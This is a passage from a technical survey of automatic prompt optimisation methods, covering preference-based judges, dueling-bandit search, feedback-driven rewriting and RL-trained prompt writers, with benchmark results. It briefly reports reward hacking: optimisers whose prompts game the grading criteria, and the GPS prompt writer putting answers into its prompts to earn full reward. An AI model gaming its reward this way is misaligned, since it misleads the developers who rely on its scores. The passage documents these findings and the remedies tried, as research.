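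More examples help only if the judge is right more often than wrong. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and its errors are independent. A majority vote over five examples then favours the better prompt 68% of the time, and a vote over 51 examples does so about 93% of the time. If the judge is right only 45% of the time, going from five examples to 51 lowers the chance of choosing the better prompt from 41% to about 24%. PrefPO's judge reads all the examples together and doesn't hold a vote, but the same problem arises if it disagrees with the answer key about what counts as ambiguous. It will then make the same mistake on every relevant example, so using fifty examples will only make the wrong verdict look better supported.

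Movie recommendation probably fails for a similar reason, since a judge can make a plausible case for more than one film. The judge's own ability on a task is a poor predictor of whether removing the labels will lower the score. GPT-5 scored 0.824 on movie recommendation and 0.706 on judging causes, yet removing the labels lowered PrefPO's score by 8.5 points on the first and not at all on the second. On causes, even the labelled search gained only about four points over the unoptimised prompt, so the labels could add little.

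### IFEval-Hard and repeated runs

Label-free judging works much better when the outputs themselves show whether they meet the criteria. IFEval contains 541 requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Singhal and colleagues kept the 148 on which GPT-4o failed at least once in twenty runs and called them IFEval-Hard. PrefPO's judge received the criteria in words and picked the better prompt 82.3% of the time. The average rewrite raised the score by 13.6 points.

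PrefPO found a prompt that passed all twenty runs for 82.4% of the requests, compared with 84.5% for TextGrad. The confidence intervals, about six points either way, overlap widely. A separate judge flagged TextGrad's prompts for gaming the criteria more than twice as often as PrefPO's. PrefPO had already reached 78% after five of its fifteen iterations.

These percentages measure how repeatable a prompt's results are on a single request, not how well it handles new inputs. Each search optimised a prompt for one request, such as a poem about two people in a coffee shop that had to end with a fixed sentence. The twenty runs then repeated that request with the same prompt. Conditions were also favourable, since GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, which minimises random variation. A shop that needs one prompt for thousands of different e-mails cannot use such a score to judge whether its prompt will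 work on them.

Singhal and colleagues also tried other models as judge and optimiser on IFEval-Hard. The score was 82.4% with Claude 4.5 Opus in both roles, 72.3% with the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, and 68.2% with GPT-4o. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the score to 74.3% when only the judge changed, and to 79.7% when only the optimiser changed. They advise developers with a limited budget to spend it on the optimiser. That makes sense for this design, because the optimiser also reads the outputs and can notice faults that a weak judge missed. The task model was GPT-4o throughout, so the experiment shows that other models can run the search, but not that the resulting prompts work on other models.

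### Many verdicts and no criticism: the Prompt Duel Optimizer

PrefPO uses only fifteen verdicts per search, though on BBH each one covers up to fifty questions. Singhal and colleagues tried to learn more from these verdicts by giving every prompt a chess-style Elo rating and always comparing the two highest-rated prompts. On IFEval-Hard this scored 81.1%, no better than choosing pairs at random, and they suspect that ratings based on so few verdicts are mostly noise.

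The Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO), introduced in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, collects many more verdicts. A standard BBH run produces 750, from thirty rounds of 25 comparisons, each on a single input. Like APOHF, PDO treats the search as a dueling bandit problem, but it does not assume that each prompt has a hidden score. It counts how often each prompt has beaten each other prompt. The best prompt is the Copeland winner, the one that beats the largest number of rivals more than half the time. This definition works even when preferences run in a circle. But PDO has no embeddings to show that two prompts are alike, so it must learn about every pair separately.

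If prompt i has beaten prompt j W_ij times and lost W_ji times, PDO represents its belief about the probability that i wins by the distribution

Beta(W_ij + 1, W_ji + 1).

For a pair that has never met, this distribution is flat between 0 and 1. After 18 wins and 2 losses, its mean is 19/22, or 0.86, and most of its weight lies close to that value. Double Thompson sampling uses these distributions to choose each pair:

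1. The program gives every prompt the benefit of the doubt, counts how many rivals it could still plausibly beat, and keeps the prompts with the highest count.
2. For each remaining prompt, it draws a random win probability against every rival from the distributions. The prompt with the most draws of at least one half becomes the favourite.
3. It sets aside the rivals that the favourite has clearly beaten. For each of the others, it draws a new probability of beating the favourite, and the rival with the highest draw becomes the challenger.

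Suppose the favourite has won 18 of 20 comparisons with one rival and has never been compared with another. If both rivals are still eligible, the untested one gets the higher draw about 86% of the time. The program therefore spends most of its comparisons on pairs whose outcome is still uncertain, but never completely rules out a rival that may only have been unlucky.

At rounds 10 and 20, PDO drops the ten weakest of its twenty prompts and has a model write ten variants of the top three. The model gets general tips, such as changing the tone or adding an example, but no explanation of why a prompt lost. The variants still significantly raised accuracy on eight of sixteen BBH tasks and did not significantly lower it on any.

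With Llama-3.3-70B as task model, judge and prompt writer, PDO had the highest accuracy of the methods that use no labels on 13 of the 16 tasks. The main competing method, SPO, from *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025), rewrites the current best prompt and keeps whichever version's outputs the judge prefers. On Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, PDO scored 0.942 and SPO 0.818.

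PDO also scored higher than SPO in a third team's tests. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPA*, compared the methods on five benchmarks with GPT-4o mini as task model and judge. PDO averaged 67.5%, against 61.6% for a plain prompt, 66.3% for SPO and 66.6% for OPRO, which uses labels. Their own method, UPA, averaged 69.3%. It grows a tree of rewrites, compares each with the prompt it came from, and ends with a tournament among the five most promising. Comparing every rewrite with the original prompt instead lowered the average to 65.9%, because most rewrites easily beat the original and the verdicts no longer separated good rewrites from mediocre ones.

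### A stronger judge or more information

PDO's worst failure was on geometric shapes, one of the tasks where PrefPO also needed labels. The prompt that the judge favoured scored 0.598 on the test set. Using labels to choose from the same candidates raised the score to 0.712, so the search had found better prompts that the judge did not select. When two prompts gave different answers, Llama-3.3-70B as judge picked the right one only 59% of the time, compared with 89% on a task about tracking seven objects and 85% on Web of Lies. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge, the figures rose to 87%, 98% and 99%, and PDO overtook SPO on geometric shapes. A developer can therefore pay for a strong judge during the search and still run the finished prompt on a cheap model.

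In PDO, when both prompts gave the same answer, the judge compared their reasoning instead. On several tasks, these verdicts were a poor guide to which prompt was more accurate. Counting a win on reasoning as 0.7 to 0.3 instead of 1 to 0 generally led the search to better prompts across six tasks.

The information a judge is given can matter more than which model is used as the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that saw only a system's output with judges that also saw the source material. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty outputs a judge flags and the share of sound ones it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, the best judge without the source scored 0.587, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. In the shop example, a judge that reads only the JSON cannot tell that 48213 is an invoice number. It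 also needs the e-mail, and if the shop wants dates in a particular format, the criteria must specify it.

### Keeping the criticism: Feedback Descent

PDO discards the judge's reasons, and PrefPO uses each criticism for one rewrite. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) keeps all the feedback. Its program stores only the best version so far of a text, which may be a prompt, a drawing written as code or the formula of a molecule. A language model reads this version with all the feedback so far and proposes an improvement. An evaluator compares the two and explains its choice. The new version replaces the old one only if it wins, but the program saves the explanation either way, so the model can also learn from failed attempts.

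The argument for adding criticism is that a verdict alone gives the optimiser at most one bit of information, enough to show that a rewrite failed but not which sentence was at fault. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised search for the top of a smooth hill in d dimensions. If the program tries N random points and keeps the best, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/d). A hundred tries cut the error by a factor of about a hundred in two dimensions, but by only 37% in twenty dimensions. If feedback points uphill on average, the error falls by a constant fraction at each step, whatever the number of dimensions. Prompts are not points on a smooth hill, and Lee and colleagues offer the result as motivation, not as a guarantee.

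Feedback Descent needs labelled training examples to optimise prompts. It runs the old and new prompts on these examples and sorts them into four groups: both prompts right, both wrong, only the old one right, and only the new one right. A language model proposes about twenty hypotheses per group about what the examples have in common, then checks every example against every hypothesis. The program keeps a hypothesis if it covers at least three examples, passes a statistical test at the 10% level and has enough lift, which is the rate of an outcome among matching examples divided by its rate among all examples.

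Suppose the old prompt handled 100 e-mails correctly, 20 of which mention an invoice, and the new prompt fails on 10 of the 100, including 8 that mention an invoice. The failure rate is 40% for invoice e-mails and 10% overall, a lift of 4. The threshold for this kind of difference is 2, so the optimiser is told that the new prompt fails more often on invoice e-mails. This is a sounder basis for a rewrite than a judge's impression, although some false patterns will get through. The program tests its hypotheses on the same examples that suggested them, and 80 hypotheses tested at the 10% level could produce up to eight false patterns by chance, before the lift requirement removes some.

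Lee and colleagues compared their results with the published GEPA scores on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Feedback Descent, Qwen3-8B | GEPA, Qwen3-8B | Feedback Descent, GPT-4.1 Mini | GEPA, GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 60.0 | 62.3 | 68.3 | 69.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 38.8 | 38.6 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 60.0 | 52.3 | 57.7 | 51.7 |
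| PUPA (protecting private data) | 90.9 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 94.5 |

Feedback Descent and GEPA have averages within about a point of each other for both models. Feedback Descent uses a simpler search, since it keeps one prompt while GEPA keeps a pool, but the table doesn't show how much the written feedback contributed.

The evidence on how much the criticism adds comes from a search for drug-like molecules. The full method averaged 9.91 on a score for binding and drug-likeness. With only the verdicts, it averaged 8.17. With explanations shuffled between molecules, it averaged 7.81, which was worse than sampling without any feedback. The content of the explanations clearly mattered, but they included computed chemical properties and comparisons with known drugs, which is far more than a judge can say about two prompts from reading their outputs. Singhal and colleagues varied PrefPO's models, sampling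 rule and optimiser instructions but did not report a version without the criticism, so it remains open how much of PrefPO's gain depends on it.

### Position bias and self-preference

Language models that compare two texts often favour whichever comes first. PDO shuffles the order of the outputs for every comparison, which stops the bias from helping any one prompt but leaves it in the data as noise. UPA asks for each verdict twice, once in each order, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 strongly favours the output shown first. It then combines the two scores s as

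½ [s(a, b) + 6 − s(b, a)].

If a judge answers 5 both times purely because of position, the combined score is 3, which is a tie. Peng and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% without this correction. This small drop may be partly chance, since each result came from three runs, and the correction doubles the number of judge calls. Lee and colleagues were stricter when they compared drawings. They accepted a winner only if it won in both orders, and discarded the comparison if this didn't happen within three tries.

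A judge may also favour the style of its own model family. The PDO study used Llama 3.3 both to guide the search and to score the final answers on MS MARCO, a set of questions from real web searches, so it also had four other models rescore the answers from ten PDO prompts and ten SPO prompts. PDO kept its lead under all four, by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.18 under Llama. Llama's bias is therefore unlikely to explain PDO's lead over SPO. The result is weaker evidence about the gain over an unoptimised prompt, because both methods had searched for prompts that Llama preferred.

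Before relying on a judge, a developer can test it on labelled examples where two prompts give different answers and exactly one is right, counting how often the judge picks the right one. Fifty such examples are enough to distinguish a judge that is right 87% of the time from a coin toss, but usually not one that is right 59% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that smaller difference requires about 190 examples.

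## Training a model to write prompts

The optimisers described so far use an existing language model to write new prompts. Its weights never change, so it doesn't get better at writing prompts from one search to the next. Another approach trains the model that writes the prompts, rewarding it when they improve the task model's performance. The task model's own weights stay fixed.

### The objective and one update

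In reinforcement-learning terms, the prompt writer is the policy π and each prompt p is an action. Training adjusts the writer's weights to maximise

E[R(p)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), with p ~ π(· | s).

Here s is the writer's input, such as a seed prompt or some failed examples, and R(p) is the task model's average score with prompt p on a batch of inputs. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio that RLHF uses to penalise drift. It measures how far the writer's distribution over prompts has moved from that of π₀, the writer before training. The penalty discourages strange wording unless that wording raises R(p) enough to outweigh it.

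The reward depends on the task model's output, and a developer who can only query that model cannot compute how a small change to the prompt would change the score. Training therefore samples several prompts, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. Older systems mostly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward and judges each sample against that prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network and compares samples with one another. The advantage of prompt i in a group is

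A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean score and σ its standard deviation. In practice, as in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the program adds a small constant to σ so that it never divides by zero.

Suppose the writer reads the shop's seed prompt and produces four new versions, which get five, six, seven and eight of ten e-mails right. The scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.112, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update moves the weights in the direction

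Σ A_i ∇ log π(p_i | s),

which raises the probability of the wording in the two better prompts and lowers that of the other two. A clipping rule limits the size of each step. With a clip ratio of 0.2, the writer gains nothing by making a word in a good prompt more than 1.2 times as likely as it was when the prompt was sampled.

If all four prompts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the writer learns nothing from them. Because the method divides by σ, the advantages would be the same if the scores were only a tenth as far apart, so it responds as strongly to trivial differences as to large ones. Many of those differences are due to chance. If each prompt ran on its own ten e-mails, four prompts that were each correct 65% of the time would typically show about as much spread as the scores in the example.

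### RLPrompt, TEMPERA and PRewrite

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained only a small network inserted into distilGPT-2, a small language model whose own weights stayed frozen. The combined model, used as the policy, wrote prompts of two or five tokens (words or word fragments). The task model, RoBERTa-large, classified texts by filling in a blank with a label word such as "great" or "terrible". The reward was the probability of the right label minus that of the most likely wrong one, with extra weight when the right label was more likely.

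With 16 training examples per class, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% on seven classification datasets, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts and 69.5% for retraining RoBERTa-large on the same examples. But the prompts were mostly gibberish that a person would not have written and could not have checked by reading. One prompt for rewriting negative sentences as positive ones, or the reverse, was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When Deng and colleagues restricted the policy to fluent wording on this task, the score for preserving the sentence's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

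*TEMPERA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) kept prompts readable by limiting the kinds of edit the policy could make. The policy starts from a human-written instruction with a few worked examples and edits it for each input in a series of steps. It can swap, repeat or delete phrases, exchange worked examples, or replace label words. The reward for each edit is the resulting change in the score for the right label. These changes add up to the difference in score between the first prompt and the final one, so the policy gains nothing from an edit that it later undoes.

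TEMPERA scored 85.5% on AG News, a task of sorting news articles into four topics, compared with 77.2% for RLPrompt. Its lead on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, is less certain. Zhang and colleagues list 90.1% for RLPrompt and 91.9% for TEMPERA, but Deng and colleagues report 92.5% for RLPrompt's five-token version. TEMPERA also uses the task model's internal activations to represent the current prompt, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

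*PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) used a full language model, Google's PaLM 2-S, as the policy. The policy receives the seed prompt with a general request to rephrase it or add requirements, and PPO with a KL penalty trains it using the task model's accuracy as the reward. When PaLM 2-S was also the task model, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 85.2% on AG News and from 29.9% to 53.6% on GSM8K. With the larger PaLM 2-L as the task model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 37.0% to 83.8%, compared with 83.9% for the best search method tested. The GSM8K gains are large partly because the seed prompt was only the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark.

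On AG News, a small change in wording raised accuracy by 7.6 points. The seed prompt asked the model to categorise an article and numbered the four topics, while one of PRewrite's prompts asked it to classify the article and listed the same topics without numbers. Every prompt PRewrite produced was readable. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the capable starting model and the KL penalty, but they did not test the two separately.

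### GRPO and the newer prompt writers

Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025), in *PRL*, trained a prompt writer with GRPO, using Qwen2.5-7B as both writer and task model. The writer reasons about the task before writing the prompt. Its reward depends on whether it puts its reasoning and prompt in the required format, and whether the task model's answers are valid and correct. *TAPR* (2026), another rewriter trained with GRPO, describes itself as the first, although it came more than a year after PRL.

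PRL averaged 82.1% on seven classification datasets, compared with 81.1% for the best competing search method and 75.6% for one set of hand-written prompts. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, it scored 44.4%, about four points more than the next-best method. The prompt-writing model began to invent worked examples, although the reward had no term for them. After 500 training steps, its prompt for film reviews was a plain instruction, and by step 1,200 it included two made-up reviews with their labels. The model never added examples to its prompts for summarising chats. Batorski and colleagues also tested whether a larger model could do as well without training. They sampled up to 100 prompts from Qwen2.5-72B for one dataset and kept the one that did best on validation data, but its test score stayed well below PRL's.

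PRL does not show its prompt-writing model how the task model fails. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), who also developed PrefPO, addressed this in a later system, *RLPE*. It gives Qwen3.5-9B ten questions with the task model's responses and whether each was correct, and Qwen then writes one prompt for the whole task. The reward is the task model's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt. The paper's example prompt is in ordinary English even though the KL penalty is set to zero. The starting model may therefore matter more for readability than the penalty does, although a run of only 50 training steps gives the model's writing little time to drift.

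They trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) and PlanBench (planning how to stack blocks). None of the writers trained on a fourth benchmark, JustLogic, which tests deduction. The table gives the accuracy of the task model, gpt-oss-20b, averaged over ten prompts from each writer.

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | Qwen3.5-9B, trained | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
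|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 34.8% | 40.3% | 51.6% | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 15.3% | 19.7% | 27.5% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| PlanBench | 5.2% | 22.3% | 46.6% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| JustLogic | 48.4% | 50.0% | 53.0–54.4% | 59.6% | 55.4% |

On the first two benchmarks, a small model trained to write prompts beat two far larger models from July 2026. It also beat GEPA and TextGrad there, even though both used GPT-5.6 Sol to write prompts and validation data to choose the final one. The trained model could also revise prompts, though it had not been trained to. When it revised the untrained model's Enigmata prompts, scores rose by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 when GPT-5.6 Sol revised them.

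However, the experimental setup favoured prompts that make a model work harder. The task model ran at low reasoning effort, and Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks where raising the effort greatly improved its accuracy. The printed prompt instructs the model not to guess, to include every intermediate step and not to reduce its effort. A developer might get part of the same gain by raising the effort setting.

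Trained prompt writers suit image generation because most people's requests leave out so much. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) trained a rewriter with supervised learning, then with PPO. In *APE* (unrelated to Automatic Prompt Engineer), Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use GRPO, or a variant for several rewards at once, to train small models that expand requests for a frozen image model, and they score the resulting images. One version rewrites the request in a single pass. Another first decides which aspects need more detail, such as lighting or position, then rewrites each one and joins the pieces. They report that training moved their models from 9% behind commercial prompt enhancers to between 3% behind and 2% ahead.

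A longer prompt can still depart from the request. In one example, a user asks for a Shiba Inu with a square watermelon for a body, and the trained rewriter also turns the dog's head into a slice of watermelon. Image prompts have no single right answer, so such a change lowers the reward only if the scoring model detects it.

### Black-Box Prompt Optimization: learning from preferred responses

None of these rewards comes directly from people's preferences. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO; Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the human feedback in RLHF. It starts from the same kind of data as a reward model: a request, a response that someone preferred and one that they rejected. BPO uses this data to change how the request is worded, whereas RLHF uses it to change how the model answers.

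Cheng and colleagues sampled 15,000 such triples from four public datasets and kept 14,395 after filtering. People provided the preferences in three of the datasets, including through volunteers' ratings and votes in Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models. GPT-4 made the choices in the fourth dataset, which supplied 5,000 triples, about a third of the total.

ChatGPT then turned each triple into a pair of prompts:

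1. It compared the two responses for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.
2. It rewrote the request so that a model would be more likely to produce something like the preferred response.
3. Simple rules removed faulty results, such as rewrites in the wrong format.

ChatGPT was instructed to keep all the information in the request and not to copy in details that appeared only in the good response. Otherwise the rewritten request could contain the answer. Suppose someone asks how to get over jet lag and prefers a reply with a day-by-day plan to one with general remarks. The rewritten request might ask for practical steps for each day, but should not list the steps. The filtering did not test whether the new request led to a better response.

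Finally, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to produce the improved request from the original one. The loss on a pair is

−(1/N) Σ log P(x_t | X_user, x_<t),

where X_user is the original request, x_t is token number t of the improved one, x_<t stands for the tokens before it, and N is its length. This is supervised training on preference data, not reinforcement learning. The rewriter imitates ChatGPT's rewrites. It never tries a prompt, sees a response or receives a reward. Once trained, it needs only the user's request, so it must have learned what people's preferences tend to have in common.

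Cheng and colleagues tested it on four sets of requests, with GPT-4 comparing the responses to the rewritten and original requests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rewritten request won about 54% of comparisons, lost 32% and tied the rest. The paper's headline "22% increase in the win rate" is the margin of wins over losses. That margin was 10.1 points for GPT-4 and 8.8 for Claude 2. With an early Claude model as judge, the margins for the three models were 19.3, 9.2 and 7.1 points, in the same order.

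They also compared BPO with RLHF on Vicuna, an open chat model. BPO with the unmodified seven-billion-parameter Vicuna beat a version trained by PPO by 13.8 points. It beat a version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, by only 0.2 points; with the larger Vicuna, the margin was 0.9. The result against DPO is a tie, although the abstract says BPO can outperform both methods. BPO and DPO work well together. DPO alone beat the original small Vicuna by 20.4 points, and DPO with BPO beat it by 29.1.

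The preference data seems to account for much of the gain. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the requests without preferred and rejected responses to learn from, the average margin was 4.6 points instead of 22.0, and on one test set its rewrites lost more often than they won. That comparison is also between a trained rewriter and an untrained one, so the data may not explain the whole difference. The judges may also have favoured BPO because its prompts often ask for explanations and fuller coverage, which make responses longer. GPT-4 was told to ignore length, but it may not have done so.

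Cheng and colleagues report that some rewrites narrowed a general request to particular topics and others contradicted the request. Given a passage to summarise, the rewriter tended to alter the passage as well as the instruction, and it did little for maths questions. Running it repeatedly helped for four rounds and then slightly lowered the margin. In their example, a user asks what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. By the fifth round, the prompt also asks about a chain of events in which the code was not cracked "and the Holocaust could have been prevented". The added clause makes no sense, though they present the result as more specific and complete.

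### One prompt for all inputs or a new one for each

RLPrompt (for classification), PRewrite, PRL and RLPE each produce a fixed prompt, and the developer can then discard the model that wrote it. TEMPERA and BPO write a new prompt for every input. TEMPERA provides the best evidence on this difference, because Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without access to the input.

| Dataset | Same edits for all inputs | Edits for each input |
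|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| MR (film reviews) | 87.4% | 88.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 81.3% | 84.3% |

Writing a prompt for each input thus brought no gain on the easiest task and three points on the hardest. Cheng and colleagues found a larger difference between BPO and OPRO on eight kinds of request. OPRO searched for one prompt per kind, using 200 examples of each, and its prompts lowered scores on more than half of the kinds. For summaries, one search produced a prompt asking for the advantages and disadvantages of "this technique", which makes no sense for most texts. BPO improved scores on most kinds without using any of these examples. But OPRO's failure came from a poor search result as well as from the use of one prompt, since a sensible fixed instruction to summarise would have avoided this problem.

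A fixed prompt can be adapted to a task as a whole and can include rules for special cases. The shop could write "if the e-mail mentions several orders, return a list", but it can't write a rule for a case that nobody anticipated. A rewriter can tailor the prompt to each e-mail, for instance by pointing out that the e-mail contains twelve orders and an invoice number. But it writes the prompt without seeing the task model's answer, and its prompts won't reflect a change in the shop's date format unless someone adds that information to its input or retrains it. It also adds a model call to every request, and the developer can't review its prompts in advance.

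A model that sees the question when it writes a prompt may also answer it. In *GPS*, Batorski and Swoboda (2025) trained a model to write a prompt for each input and found that it could put the answer in the prompt. That earns full reward, but the result then depends on the prompt writer's ability instead of the task model's. They tried two remedies. In the first, a judge model checks each prompt and subtracts 1 from the reward if the answer is there. In the second, the prompt is sometimes scored on different examples from the same task, where a leaked answer is useless. The second remedy favours more general prompts, so it loses some of the benefit of writing one for each input.

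### New tasks, users and task models

Batorski and Swoboda trained GPS on maths, logic and programming, then tested it on tasks it had not seen. For sentence simplification, the version of GPS with the judge scored 52.1 on a standard measure, compared with 43.8 for a hand-written prompt and 52.3 for PRL, which was trained on that task. For summaries, the better version of GPS scored 40.0 on word overlap with a reference, compared with 32.8 for the hand-written prompt and 42.5 for PRL. GPS also writes several prompts per input and keeps the majority answer, or the text most similar to the others. This voting may explain part of its gain.

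RLPE's results on JustLogic were weaker. The three writers had trained on different benchmarks, but they scored within 1.4 points of one another and all beat the untrained model, which suggests that they had learned something general about prompting. However, they beat it by only three to four and a half points, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better without any special training.

Tests on new users are rarer. *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Personalized Text Generation* (2023) trained its rewriter on one set of users and tested it on another. The study first used supervised training on the best variants of existing prompts. These variants contained nothing new, so the rewriter almost always copied, reordered or deleted parts of the original prompt. The study then used reinforcement learning with the whole vocabulary available, so that the rewriter could also add words.

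A prompt writer that raises accuracy for one task model can lower it for another. Singhal and colleagues gave their Enigmata writer new responses from each of five other task models and had it write new prompts for each one. Average accuracy rose by 12.3 points for gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model used in training, and by 1.2 for GPT-5 nano. It fell by 1.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and 3.4 for Gemma 4 26B. The best of ten prompts gained 8.5 points on GPT-5 nano, but it was picked using test set results, so part of that gain is luck. A developer using this writer with an unrelated model should still generate several prompts and compare them with the plain one on validation data.

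PRL's summarising prompts carried over unchanged from Qwen to Llama-3.1-8B. They scored 39.4 on word overlap, against 33.3 for a hand-written prompt, though the best rival's prompts reached 38.7 and the results varied by almost three points between runs. Even RLPrompt's gibberish prompts worked on other models to some extent. Two-token prompts learned on RoBERTa-base scored 88.2% there and 89.9% on RoBERTa-large, but prompts learned on RoBERTa-large dropped from 90.7% to 76.8% on a much smaller RoBERTa model. BPO's rewriter improved results for every model in its main tests, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, perhaps because its training data included responses from many models.

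### Noisy rewards, collapse and cost

Some inputs are easy and others too hard whatever the prompt, so differences in difficulty between inputs can hide differences between prompts. Deng and colleagues compare prompts only on the same input, subtracting the mean score for that input and dividing by the standard deviation, much as GRPO now does. Without this step, training with the original settings easily collapsed, and they had to rescale the rewards by hand to fix it. Singhal and colleagues address the problem before training by running known good and bad prompts on the data and keeping only the questions that the task model gets right more often with the good prompts. This removed up to half of the training questions for some benchmarks.

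A finer-grained reward can help, provided it reflects the real goal. On Natural Questions, a set of search queries, PRewrite's prompts scored 29.3% when the reward required an exact match with the right answer, and 30.6% when it gave partial credit for overlapping words. With a reward based on perplexity alone, which measures how unlikely the task model is to produce the correct answer, accuracy fell to 12.7%, about half the seed prompt's 24.1%. Combining perplexity with partial credit gave the best result, 32.3%.

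Training can also leave the writer producing only a narrow range of prompts. Each update makes successful wording more likely, and nothing in the reward favours variety. After training, PRewrite's single most likely prompt for film reviews was "sentiment classification", and the best of ten random samples was "sentiment classification from text". Using the best of ten instead of the most likely prompt raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on any of the four datasets. The final version of the writer is also not always the best source of prompts. PRL tests prompts at regular intervals during training and keeps the best one found. When Batorski and colleagues sampled only from the finished writer, average accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.5%, below several methods that need no training.

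The main practical objection to training a prompt writer is the amount of computation it takes. PRL trains a new writer for every dataset, which takes 48 hours on two A100 graphics processors, though good prompts often appear much earlier. RLPE's training tests 12,800 prompts on ten questions each, which requires about 128,000 answers for one benchmark if the task model answers each question once. For an agent that takes many steps, each test of the writer's text may require a complete run of the task. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) trains a model to warn such an agent of likely mistakes. It first uses supervised training to teach the model when to warn and what to say, then applies GRPO with the agent's success as the reward.

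### What GEPA's comparison with GRPO measured

Agrawal and colleagues claim in the title of their GEPA paper that rewriting prompts can outperform reinforcement learning. The GRPO runs in their experiment changed the task model's own weights, so GEPA's six-point lead over them does not show how it compares with a prompt writer trained by GRPO.

RLPE's trained writer beat GEPA, a search method, on two of four benchmarks, Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard. GEPA won on PlanBench, by 50.8% to 46.6%, and on JustLogic, by 65.5% to at most 54.4%. Training one RLPE writer takes about five times as many task-model answers as the GRPO runs in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, and at least eighteen times as many as their GEPA searches. A developer with a single task therefore has good reason to try a search first. A trained writer makes more sense for someone who needs many prompts for similar tasks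 and the same task model, because one training run then serves all of them.

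## Learning from contrasts between good and bad prompts or examples

Training a prompt writer uses thousands of scored prompts to update a model's weights. A search can use scored prompts with less compute, by showing an unchanged language model which ones did well and which did badly and asking it how they differ. Some methods compare whole prompts, while others keep one prompt and compare the inputs it handles correctly with those it gets wrong.

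### Comparing whole prompts

Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Contrastive Prompts*, introduced a method they call LCP. It starts from the prompt "Let's solve the problem." and runs for up to 50 rounds, each with four steps:

1. The task model answers 50 training questions, and the program picks three that it got wrong.
2. A language model explains why the right answer to each question is right, then summarises what the three explanations have in common, leaving out names and numbers. The summary supplies a candidate prompt. The program repeats this with other failures until it has ten candidates.
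3. The program scores the candidates on the training questions and ranks them together with prompts from earlier rounds.
4. The language model sees the three best and three worst prompts with their scores, and writes a new prompt that follows the pattern of the good ones.

In the shop example, the three best prompts might all include an instruction to return only the JSON object, while the three worst include one to give a helpful reply. The model can then write a prompt that keeps the JSON instruction and drops the one about helpfulness. But the six prompts also differ in many other ways, including length and tone, so the model may base the new prompt on a difference that didn't cause the better results.

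Li and colleagues tested LCP on 17 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, using Claude 3 Sonnet both to answer the questions and to write the prompts. They compared it with OPRO and with AutoHint, which turns a summary of failures directly into a prompt. AutoHint produced nothing usable on four tasks, which left 30 comparisons. LCP won 23 of them (76.67%) when the program kept the prompt with the best training score, and 20 (66.67%) when it kept the prompt from the last round.

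A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, and some of these wins were over broken prompts. On hyperbaton, where the model chooses the better ordered of two sentences, OPRO scored 42.5%, which is worse than guessing. AutoHint scored 2% on a logic puzzle with seven possible answers. Such scores probably mean the scoring program could not read the format of the answers. Li and colleagues also reimplemented both rival methods, because they had no access to the models used in the original experiments.

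LCP did best on puzzles that need several steps of reasoning, but did worse than other methods on some tasks that depend on language or general knowledge. On snarks, which asks which of two statements is sarcastic, it scored 70.98% against AutoHint's 84.40%. It also trailed OPRO by six points on questions about dates and by about six on questions about coloured objects.

To measure the effect of the contrast, Li and colleagues ran LCP with a plain ranked list of prompts in place of the best and worst groups. With prompts chosen by training score, LCP scored higher with the contrast on 13 of the 17 tasks, and the published scores average 81.5% with it and 78.1% without it. With prompts from the last round, both versions average 78.9%. The contrast may therefore help the search find a good prompt at some point without improving the final one. Reducing the number of candidates per round from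 ten to two had about as large an effect, lowering the average for prompts chosen by training score to 77.6%.

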